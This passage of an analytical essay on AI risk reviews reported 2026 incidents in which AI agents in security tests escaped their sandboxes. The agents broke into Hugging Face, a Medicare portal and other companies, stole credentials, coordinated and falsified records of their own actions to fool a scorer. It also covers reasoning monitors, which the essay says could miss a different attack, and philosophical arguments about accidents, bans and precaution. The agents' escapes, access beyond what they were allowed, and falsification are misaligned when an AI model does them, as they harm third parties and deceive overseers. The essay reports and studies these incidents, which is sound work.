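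The conspicuous attack on Hugging Face led to the discovery of the two quieter cases. It prompted Anthropic to start its review, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a wider review that followed. The Australian government's systems had not detected the agent, and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July.

### The case for eventual harm

These incidents support the claim that flawed systems do harm, and ordinary flaws were enough to cause it. The agents pushed too hard to finish a task or were mistaken about where they were.

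Anthropic's figures also show that a very small failure rate can still produce harm. Six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 independent runs would have a 99% chance of at least one break-in. The actual runs weren't independent, since four of the six break-ins targeted the same company in the same fictional scenario. Most of the danger came from a few badly set-up tests, and more runs of a properly sealed test would not have added to it.

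Whether the models or the tests were at fault is partly disputed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Anthropic considers its own incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked while acting on a false belief. That describes most of what happened fairly, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, and Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour. The claim of eventual harm only requires behaviour that differs from what people intended, so these cases support it under either description.

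The rate of harm also depends heavily on how people set the systems up. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and software that the company's commercial coding agent uses could reduce the model's tendency to attack computers outside the test to less than 1% of the previous level. Such attacks would still be possible even if that reduction held up outside the experiments.

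### How small the harms were

No report of the three cases mentions an injury, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the effect of the Medicare incident "relatively minor". Ordinary data breaches have been far larger. A 2022 breach at Medibank, Australia's largest health insurer, compromised personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail.

Most of the damage was also of a kind that people know how to repair. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff replaced stolen passwords and rebuilt servers. They also found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, and checked that its published software was clean. These findings mattered more than the repairs, because harmful code in widely used software could have spread to many other organisations.

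AI systems also helped with recovery, although a safeguard against misuse hindered it. An AI-assisted monitoring system detected the attack at Hugging Face, and other models analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days. Staff first tried commercial models, but these refused the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face had to use a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead.

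Unlike a stolen password, which can be changed, a private file can't be made secret again once somebody has copied it. These harms therefore mostly belong in the small and irreversible cell of the earlier table, with the deleted book. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, also mentions agents altering a third party's database, which the owner can repair only with a good copy of the original.

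People deserve only part of the credit for keeping the harm small. The attack on Hugging Face weakened before OpenAI knew about it. Wijk and colleagues report that by the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' test runs had ended, including those of every agent they had identified as a main coordinator. The stolen information had also turned out to be of little use for fooling the scorer, so the agents had less reason to continue. An agent with a longer task, or one that the stolen information helped, might have gone further.

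In Anthropic's case, the public software library's automatic checks removed the harmful package, although nobody at the library knew that an AI agent had made it. General defences like these can stop an unforeseen attack. But 15 machines ran the package before it was removed. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

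### What a record without a catastrophe can rule out

If a catastrophe means at least a million deaths, none of the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger was one. A simple rule gives an upper limit on how common catastrophes could be among similar incidents.

If a share $s$ of incidents are catastrophes and the incidents are independent, the formula for repeated chance gives the probability that $n$ of them include none. To find the share at which such a clean record would be surprising, set that probability equal to 5%:

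$$(1-s)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad s \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ comparable incidents include no catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true share of catastrophes is below $3/n$. They call this the rule of three. If the true share were above $3/n$, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is 1% for 300 incidents and about 5% for the 59 in the ledger.

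An upper limit of 5% on the share of incidents that are catastrophes rules out very little. The 59 incidents happened over about 15 months, or about 47 a year, so a 5% share would mean more than two catastrophes a year. Hardly anyone expects that many.

A longer list of incidents doesn't necessarily help either. The limit on the number of catastrophes per year is the yearly rate of incidents multiplied by $3/n$. If the record covers $T$ years, that is

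$$\frac{n}{T} \times \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{T}.$$

Finding more small incidents in the same period doesn't show that catastrophes happen less often. If researchers find ten times as many over the same 15 months, they can say that a smaller share of incidents are catastrophic, but they also learn that incidents are ten times as frequent, and the two changes cancel out. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophes happen less than once a century, they would need 300 years without one, with the risk unchanged throughout.

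### Why past incidents may not be comparable

The rule assumes that future incidents will resemble the recorded ones, but AI agents are changing quickly. If only ten of the 59 incidents involved agents as capable as the newest, an exact calculation for those agents would give a limit of 26% rather than 5%. There are no past incidents for a system more capable than any that exists, so the rule sets no limit for it.

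As AI becomes more capable, the share of incidents that become catastrophes could rise or fall. Only the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped on its own when it recognised a real target. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but rightly warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

OpenAI's data suggest the opposite possibility, that harms can become more severe without becoming more frequent. OpenAI looked back at one of the training runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack and measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly flat during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. This is a single training run, and all of these harms were small.

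The agents also did things together that Wijk and colleagues doubt one agent of similar ability could have done, even with much more time. Some agents collected information for the others at the risk of failing their own tasks. We may therefore learn little about hundreds of agents working together from evidence about single agents.

If companies don't report minor incidents, the true number of harmless ones is higher than 59, and the share of catastrophes is probably lower than the rule suggests. Secrecy is unlikely to conceal a million deaths, but it matters more if the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. If a catastrophe means the exposure of a million people's medical records, one could already have happened without the victims noticing, and nobody could be sure that the incident record contains none.

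Even when AI incidents are reported, the reports often omit details researchers need to compare them. IT Brew reports that only 12% of the disclosures in Manifold's ledger named the exact model and version, and only 24% fully explained the root cause. Researchers need the model and version to sort incidents by capability, and they need the root cause to tell whether several incidents are independent evidence or repeats of the same mistake.

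A system that concealed its aims until it could win would not appear among the known incidents. The Hugging Face agents don't fit that description, but their behavior is not wholly reassuring. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records they examined contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. Where the agents' reasoning gave a motive, it was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but a false record also misleads any person who reads it.

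### Is correction keeping up?

On the hopeful reading, these were early, survivable failures that people learned from. Within a day of starting its review, Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity tests and found all three incidents. It also temporarily halted AI training and tightened its security, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). OpenAI blocked the security test, removed 22 administrator accounts its agents had created, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI incidents.

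OpenAI is also expanding its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and wants to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. It says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it made the claim. The same monitoring could miss a different attack, particularly if future agents reveal less in their reasoning.

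The pessimistic reading starts from what happened before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. The timeline in OpenAI's own report supports this:

- By 26 May, agents had used the software service to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't allowed.
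- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in the security test, but decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found.
- On 7 July, testing resumed. On 8 July, agents got onto the internet again and started a new message board by a different method.

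The early July repair therefore lasted about a day. Staff had closed the route the agents had used, but the agents had the same tasks, were just as persistent and still had other routes to try. The service's developer had also received a report of the flaw, so the repair probably did some lasting good elsewhere, but it didn't address why the agents kept trying to get out.

Some damage outlasted the repairs. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the service. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had also been in training while the first message board was open, and shutting down a server doesn't remove whatever a model learned from using it. The accumulative argument for catastrophe depends on one harm making the next one easier, and these are small examples of that. They are far from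 showing that a whole society is losing its ability to recover.

The order in which the public heard about these incidents can make the record look worse than it is. The agent in the Medicare case entered the portal in June, before any of the July reforms. The case became public in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the reforms had failed. Only incidents that began after a change can show whether the change worked. Manifold's ledger includes incidents from as late as September, so the reforms didn't stop agents from doing harm altogether, but the total doesn't show how many incidents they prevented.

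Both readings are partly right because they describe different stages of recovery. People usually acted within days of learning about a break-in, but it could take them months to find out. The delay probably made little difference in the incidents so far, since an agent that has finished its task does no further damage. It would matter much more with an agent that used the time to extend its access. Suppose an undiscovered break-in has a 0.1% chance each day of becoming irreparable. The total risk is about 0.5% if people find it after five days, and about 8% if they find it after 84 days, as in the Medicare case.

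Discovering incidents faster would not show whether a repair had fixed the cause. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations to determine this. Investigators would ask whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work reliably. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have a newer model.

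One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Nothing in the incidents shows that it will be the last. Further warning shots depend on future systems continuing to fail in ways that people notice, and the recorded delays aren't encouraging. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. That includes time when companies knew and said nothing, so discovery was faster. But the figure leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet, so the longest delays are missing.

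## If some failure is certain, is an early small one better than a late large one?

A failure is useful as a warning only if people survive it and learn from it. If AI systems are bound to fail at some point, it might therefore be better for them to fail early, while they are weak, than late, when they are powerful. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) turn this idea into an argument against much AI safety work. They present it as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is very hard to believe.

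### The climber and the chalk

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling. Without the chalk she falls soon and breaks a few bones, and with it she falls later, perhaps from a height that kills her. Giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

The argument about AI has the same four premises:

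1. *Certain failure.* A safety failure will definitely happen.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. *Common decency.* If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

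By this argument, people shouldn't adopt safety measures that let AI grow more powerful before a failure that comes anyway. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a door, because those precautions don't make the instruments or burglars more dangerous later.

In a LessWrong discussion, one reader asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. Another objected that it leaves out the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky propose, which is to stop building more powerful systems. The second objection is right about the argument's scope. Systems don't become more powerful during a pause, so the comparison premise is false for that measure. The premise may also be false for a testing rule that delays both failures and development by a year.

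### Three thresholds for failure

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They say that other definitions would work, but that the choice is delicate. It is more delicate than they suggest, because changing the threshold changes how plausible each premise is.

| What counts as a failure | Is one certain? | Is a later first failure worse? | Do safety measures delay the first one? |
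|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm | Yes, it has already happened | Only slightly, since most harms are small | No, it is in the past |
| 10,000 deaths | Possibly, but general facts about flaws don't show it | Plausibly, since the toll could be anywhere from 10,000 to everyone | Plausibly, unless they also slow development |
| Extinction | This is the claim in dispute | No, everyone dies either way | Plausibly |

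If any harm counts, the first failure has already happened and nobody can delay it. One could apply the argument to the next harm instead, but that harm will probably be small whether it comes this month or next year, so there is little reason to want it sooner.

The argument for preferring an early failure is strongest at 10,000 deaths. If a failure this year would kill that many people and the toll doubles with each year of delay, a failure in ten years would kill about 10 million. This assumes that damage grows with capability. If defences cancelled that growth, delay would not raise the toll. Certainty is also harder to justify for a failure this large than for harm in general.

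If failure means extinction, the getting-worse premise is false. In the doubling example, the toll reaches all of humanity after about 20 years and then stops growing. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that once a fall is fatal, extra height doesn't make it worse. They reply that the harm from AI may have no maximum, since AI could torture people for ever instead of killing them. If there is a maximum, they say, the argument applies only up to a height that might be fatal.

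This causes trouble for the paper's own climber example, where failure means a fall that kills her. By that definition, the early fall that breaks a few bones isn't a failure, and every fall that does count is equally bad.

If extinction were certain, that would be a reason to take measures that delay it, because everyone alive would live longer. Two of the three philosophers say something similar in their later paper on how humanity might survive AI. They write that if every route to survival fails, people should want the end to come later rather than sooner.

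### Does a small fall end the climb?

Cappelen and colleagues sort the replies to their argument into three groups. *Optimists* deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. *Mitigators* accept that failure is certain but want to limit the damage. *Holists* accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but think people should consider everything that happens, not just the first failure.

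The holists' best example comes from the paper itself. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save the village, because the total falls from 432,000 deaths to 430,000.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but note that the example assumes the later attacks will happen regardless. If the loss of the village made people protect the town, the answer might change. On the numbers alone, losing the village would be better only if it raised the chance of saving the town by more than 6.7 percentage points (2,000 divided by 30,000). A small early failure adds to the harm of a later, larger one, so it is better only if it makes the later one less likely or less severe.

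This condition is easy to miss in the climbing story because a climber with broken bones stops climbing. An AI developer whose system fails still has its computer chips, data and methods, and so do its competitors.

Some holists argue that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, so considering many climbs doesn't change the conclusion. That argument holds if each climb starts from the ground. But if the climber falls from four feet, gets up and continues from four feet, a low first fall doesn't prevent a higher one later. AI development is more like the second case, unless a failure leads people to give up capabilities they already have.

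If people learn from failure, a *larger* first failure might even be better. Cappelen and colleagues mention an "ultra-optimistic" holist who thinks a bad fall would end all climbing for ever, while a mild one would change nothing. They call this view somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

### Can safety stay ahead?

Showing that safety measures make disasters rarer doesn't help the optimists' case, because the next disaster would then come later, when AI is more powerful.

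A chance of avoiding failure altogether could justify delaying it, but the chance may have to be large. Suppose again that the toll doubles each year, and a safety measure delays the first failure by five years. The failure would then kill 320,000 people instead of 10,000, so the measure lowers the expected toll of the first failure only if it also brings at least a 97% chance that no such failure ever happens. If the toll grows by 10% a year, a 38% chance is enough. The argument can therefore hold even if failure isn't certain, but only if damage grows quickly.

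Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep up:

- *Bottlenecking.* Safety measures depend on fallible people, rules, code and off-switches, and there is a realistic limit to how reliable these can be.
- *The perfection barrier.* Each step closer to perfect safety is harder than the last, as it is harder to hit a smaller bullseye. Causing damage takes no such precision.
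- *Equilibrium fluctuation.* People could use AI to improve safety, but even if safety and danger grow together, one will sometimes get ahead of the other. If Superman and Lex Luthor are both getting stronger, Luthor needs to be ahead only briefly.

Bottlenecking limits the reliability of each safeguard more than the reliability of all of them together. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But the failures may not be independent, especially if an AI system is trying to defeat all three safeguards.

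The argument from fluctuation is the one that leads back to eventual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues write that, "given a long enough timeline", even a stable balance will be hit by a large enough fluctuation, and efforts to limit the damage will fail catastrophically. This follows only if fluctuations can get large enough to cause catastrophe and the yearly risk doesn't fall too quickly.

A simple model shows both conditions. Suppose safety leads danger by some average amount, and the lead fluctuates randomly each year, independently of other years. A catastrophe happens in any year when the fluctuation wipes out the lead. In the last two rows below, the fluctuations follow a bell curve, and a standard deviation is their typical size.

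| Safety's average lead | Chance of catastrophe within a century | Chance over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Always bigger than the largest possible fluctuation | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed at 3 standard deviations | 13% | 100% |
| Starts at 3 standard deviations and grows by a tenth of one each year | 0.45% | 0.45% |

In the last row, a fluctuation big enough to cause a catastrophe is possible every year, but the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Slow, steady improvement is enough to make the long timeline almost harmless.

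Cappelen and colleagues would reply that the fluctuations get larger as AI advances. If they grow in proportion to the lead, catastrophe is again certain, as in the middle row. If safety and danger are evenly matched and each year's change adds to the last, the balance behaves like a gambler's fortune at even odds and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. Both cases are possible, but calling the balance an "equilibrium" doesn't show that either one holds.

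A brief period in which danger is ahead might also cause a blackout, or 10,000 deaths, without coming close to extinction.

Cappelen and colleagues add that measures to limit damage can also change when failures happen. If a measure makes some failures earlier and others later, the average death toll can rise even if the average date stays the same. In the doubling example, a failure in year 5 kills 320,000 people, but an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 gives an average toll of about 2.6 million. This effect reverses near the maximum toll. A failure in year 20 kills everyone, while an even chance of failure in year 10 or year 30 roughly halves the average toll.

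They also concede that some measures make failure both less likely and less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock help the climber avoid a fall, and she can grab them if she does fall. She may climb higher because of them and still be safer.

### Accidents that lead to a ban

An early failure can keep AI from becoming more powerful only if people respond by stopping its development. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) list four main ways humanity could survive: the science proves too hard, people ban dangerous AI research, powerful AI systems turn out not to want to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the ones that do. They call the second a "cultural plateau" and describe how a serious but survivable accident could lead to it.

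Such an accident could convince people that the danger is real. It could also give rival countries an obvious line to agree on, such as banning the specific capability that caused it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think size matters, but it works in two directions. Small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to lead to a ban, and huge ones are more persuasive but less likely to happen. (One that destroyed humanity would persuade nobody.)

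They also think that AI would have to be clearly to blame and that the fault would have to not look easy to fix. People will always be tempted to blame human error or one faulty feature. For instance, Anthropic described its 2026 break-ins as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Their precedents are the Hindenburg disaster, which they say ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They note that nobody was injured at Three Mile Island. Cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet neither has led to a ban. So the number of deaths seems to be a poor guide to whether people will stop using a technology. It may matter more whether the harm comes as a single shock and whether people already depend on the technology. If so, an early AI accident would be more likely to lead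 to a ban than one that happened after people had come to depend on AI.

The philosophers also doubt that a ban would last. They want one that protects humanity for thousands of years, but their oldest precedent for holding back a technology is less than a century old.

Accidents might also make a technology safer without a ban. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looks for this effect in self-driving cars by comparing a standardised measure of incident risk in the six months before and after each of 17 events, three of them fatal crashes. Risk rose after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and fell after a self-driving Uber killed someone in 2018, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Uber also suspended its tests in the month of the crash, so the data can't separate the effect of the death from that of the suspension. These results don't show that accidents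 make self-driving cars safer, but with so few crashes, they are hardly evidence against it.

### Should anyone let the accident happen?

*AI Survival Stories* uses a "Crucial Scenario" to illustrate how preventing a small disaster can allow a larger one. In 2030 an AI system is about to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

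In a world of eight billion people, losing the city of 100,000 would lower the expected number of deaths if it raised humanity's chance of survival by more than 1 in 80,000. The 100,000 deaths would be certain, but nobody can estimate such a small change in the chance of survival, or even be sure of its direction. The disaster might lead to a ban, or it might lead governments to race for control of a weapon they had just seen work.

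Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that the strategy still means accepting a higher risk of serious harm for an uncertain benefit. They add that campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they tried to use it.

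In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them in any morally important sense. They only want to put more resources into getting from an accident to an effective policy. That fits most of what they wrote, but the original paper also says that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents over licensing systems in advance, partly because such payments are less likely to prevent accidents. It is hard to see how that preference differs from allowing some accidents.

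Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem is that the warning may never come. An AI system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to win would cause no accident beforehand that could alert people. They suggest using public anger over jobs lost to automation instead, since job losses are harder to dismiss as a technical fault. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no good example of worries about automation leading to a permanent ban, though New Jersey still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol.

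Accumulating harm of the kind Kasirzadeh describes creates a similar problem. Kate Vredenburgh points out in a reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), that no single year of development need look alarming enough to make people stop. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that this is a political difficulty, but think the total risk would still exceed an acceptable level at some point, whether or not anyone noticed.

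### How much could a ban be worth?

*AI Survival Stories* treats its four routes to survival as layers of protection, so humanity is lost only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of working, that figure rises to about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it falls to 0.01%.

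In the 50% case, removing the possibility of a ban would double the risk to 12.5%. Accidents explain only part of that difference, because people might also agree to a ban after careful thought or because AI systems persuaded them to. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the philosophers don't treat existential catastrophe as certain. They can consistently treat a failure that kills 10,000 people as certain in one paper and give humanity a good chance of survival in the other, because an existential catastrophe is so much larger.

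Critics disagree about whether the method makes the risk look too high or too low. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) argues that it gives only an upper bound on the risk because it leaves out other ways to survive. For example, there could be many superintelligent systems, with the friendly ones restraining the rest. In their responses, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have left out much.

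In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that for someone with no idea how likely each layer is to work, the risk is higher than it first seems because of how the layers are related. A shared weakness would have this effect. Suppose all four layers have the same chance of working, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each layer's average chance is still 50%, but the chance that all four fail is 20%, rather than the 6.25% it would be if they failed independently.

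In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc questions whether conflict between humans and powerful AI systems would end in destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and most don't wipe one another out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries hold back partly because their rivals could hurt them, and humans may have no way to hurt a superintelligence. This is a good reason to expect conflict with a much stronger system to end worse than conflict with a weak one. It supports the premise that later failures are worse, but it doesn't show that an early failure would prevent them.

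## Which precautions does each claim support?

If letting small accidents happen is a poor way to prevent large ones, people need other precautions. The usual precautions against repairable harms work mostly after something has gone wrong, so they do little against a loss that leaves nobody able to respond.

Suppose a delivery company uses AI agents to plan its routes, and their mistakes cost customers \$200,000 a year. Monitoring software that catches half of the mistakes is worth buying if it costs less than \$100,000 a year. If the company is legally liable for its customers' losses, it has a reason to do this calculation itself. Nobody has to foresee every mistake, because the company can repair the damage and learn from it. The agents are certain to do some harm, but that doesn't justify switching them off if they save more than they cost.

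Liability works less well for very large harms, even repairable ones. A company worth \$10 billion can't pay more than \$10 billion. If its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing \$1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is \$1 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most \$10 million. A company that cared only about its own losses would refuse to spend \$20 million to eliminate the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, but it wouldn't work for human extinction, which would leave no courts, insurers or people to compensate.

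Trial and error fails for the same reason. Grey and Segerie conclude that existential risks require prevention rather than reaction, because nobody can learn from such a failure. Before deployment, developers would therefore test a system for dangerous abilities, restrict what it can reach, and hold it back if they can't make a good case that it is safe.

A 1% chance of extinction in the next decade would justify very expensive precautions even if the risk vanished afterwards, so the case for these limits doesn't depend on eventual catastrophe being certain.

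### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue mathematically for treating unrecoverable loss separately. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harms that stay local and allow recovery, but not for ruin, which they define as total, irreversible loss on a wide scale, such as the extinction of humanity.

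Averages can be misleading when ruin is possible. Imagine a gamble that has a 90% chance of increasing a player's fortune by half and a 10% chance of wiping it out. The average fortune grows by 35% a round (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35), so anyone who looks only at averages should keep playing. After 20 rounds, the average fortune is about 400 times the starting amount, but 88% of players have nothing. After 100 rounds, the average is about 11 trillion times the starting amount, but only about 1 player in 38,000 has any money left. The average is so high because those few players are extremely rich. Humanity is like a single player, so other players' winnings can't compensate for its ruin.

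Taleb and colleagues also warn against judging such risks one at a time. Someone who accepts a one-off 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin has no obvious reason to refuse the next one, and taking enough of these chances makes ruin almost certain. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

They add that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. Evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful, so they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky action. Doubts about the scientific models should make people more cautious, because doubt widens the range of possible outcomes, which makes the worst ones more likely.

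They intend this rule to be narrow. Nuclear power can do great damage, but the damage from a small number of plants is local, so they recommend weighing costs and benefits. They also exclude vaccines. They think the rule covers genetically modified crops because these can spread and interbreed with wild plants, and because farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas. Many people would dispute that such crops could ruin the world's food supply. The rule can't settle that dispute, since it applies only once ruin is a genuine possibility. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a failure can spread. A mistake by one company's route planner stays local, but a flaw shared by millions of copies of a model might spread.

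The ruin argument has two weaknesses. Repeated risks make ruin certain only if they don't shrink fast enough for their total to be finite. Also, if ruin is counted as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is exactly as bad as an even chance. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. A new technology has no such record, so anyone who applies the rule to one has to decide how small a probability must be to ignore, and the ruin argument doesn't supply that number.

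### When delay is risky too

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, had already argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing", because every possible step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A rule that forbids risky options therefore forbids all of them.

Taleb and colleagues reject the charge that their rule would forbid everyday life. They reply that people who cross a street don't do it blindfolded, and that one pedestrian's fatal mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. Other pedestrians may learn from it. They think progress has always come from small experiments whose failures stayed small, and their rule permits those. This is a good answer to the charge, but it leaves open what to do when acting and waiting both carry a risk of ruin.

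Advanced AI may be such a case, because it might help prevent other disasters. Suppose that deploying a system now carries a 2% chance of existential catastrophe. Ten more years of research would cut this to 1%, but the delay would carry a 0.3% chance of another existential catastrophe that the system would have prevented. The total risk of waiting would be about 1.3%, so waiting would be safer. If the chance of the other catastrophe were 1.5%, the total would be about 2.5%, and waiting would be more dangerous. If ruin is treated as infinitely bad, both options are infinitely bad in both cases, so the calculation can't show which is better.

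The obvious fix is to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin. This rule gives an answer, but it would require people to give up a cure for cancer if doing so reduced the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. Anyone who finds this absurd has to give ruin a finite weight, however large, and is then doing cost-benefit analysis again. The argument still gives good reasons to make that weight very large and to consider the combined risk from all exposures.

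Delay may also seem risky to a company whose rivals won't wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. That is possible, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. The argument is therefore a better case for limits that bind every developer than for no limits at all. Anthropic partly agrees, since it recommends third-party oversight of all the leading developers.

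Taleb and colleagues concede that precautions can create new risks of ruin. They recommend removing a source of danger rather than adding something to counteract it. By that advice, cutting an AI agent off from sensitive systems is better than building a second powerful agent to guard them. They also warn that people often mistake a local harm for ruin and overreact, which they compare to dangerous surgery for a benign growth. The LessWrong argument makes this mistake easy if "negatively impact human survival" covers any harm.

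### Irreversible harm and catastrophic harm

Sunstein accepted some forms of precaution, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposed two narrower principles. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is. He thinks they should pay something now to keep the option of preventing it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The harm doesn't have to be enormous. For example, a town might pay to protect an old building while it decides whether the building is worth keeping.

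Sunstein gives two reasons for the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which is to take special precautions against the worst case. First, people tend to underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Second, risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they don't. If nobody knows whether the chance of a disaster is one in ten or one in a million, multiplying by a best guess may give a false sense of precision.

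The first principle applies to permanent harms, such as the deleted book, and the second to large ones, such as the national blackout. Both apply to extinction. A regulator who used only the first might spend too much on protecting files, while one who used only the second might neglect a permanent loss of control because it killed nobody.

"Irreversible" also needs a limit, since everything is irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can go back in time and undo it. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, makes this point and distinguishes two other meanings. A decision may remove flexibility that people could need in an uncertain future, or it may destroy something unique. An extra year of work on a reversible project is irreversible only in the trivial sense.

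### What it is worth to keep an option open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the point about flexibility in 1974, using the choice between developing a piece of wild land and preserving it. Land left wild this year can still be developed next year, but development may be permanent. They showed that people who expect to learn more later should count the loss of the option to wait against developing now, even if they don't dislike risk.

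Suppose a government could put an AI system in charge of a public service now or one period later. The system brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, there is an 80% chance that it is sound and brings a benefit of 100, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and does 300 in harm. By then, people know which it is.

| Choice | First period | Second period if sound (80%) | Second period if harmful (20%) | Expected total |
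|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 | 100 | −300 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0 | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then decide | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Deploy now, with a working way back | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

A simple cost-benefit analysis compares the top two rows and favors deploying now, because 30 is more than 20. This comparison leaves out the chance to learn. If the government waits, it can decide not to use the system if it finds out that the system is harmful. Having that option raises the value of waiting from 20 to 80. The difference of 60 is the option value, which equals the expected loss that the government avoids (20% of 300).

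Waiting can be better even if the government isn't sure to learn the truth. If it has a chance $q$ of finding out during the wait, waiting is worth $20 + 60q$, which exceeds the 30 from deploying at once whenever $q$ is more than one in six. But if the first-period benefit were over 60 instead of 10, deploying at once would be better even if the government were certain to learn the truth by waiting.

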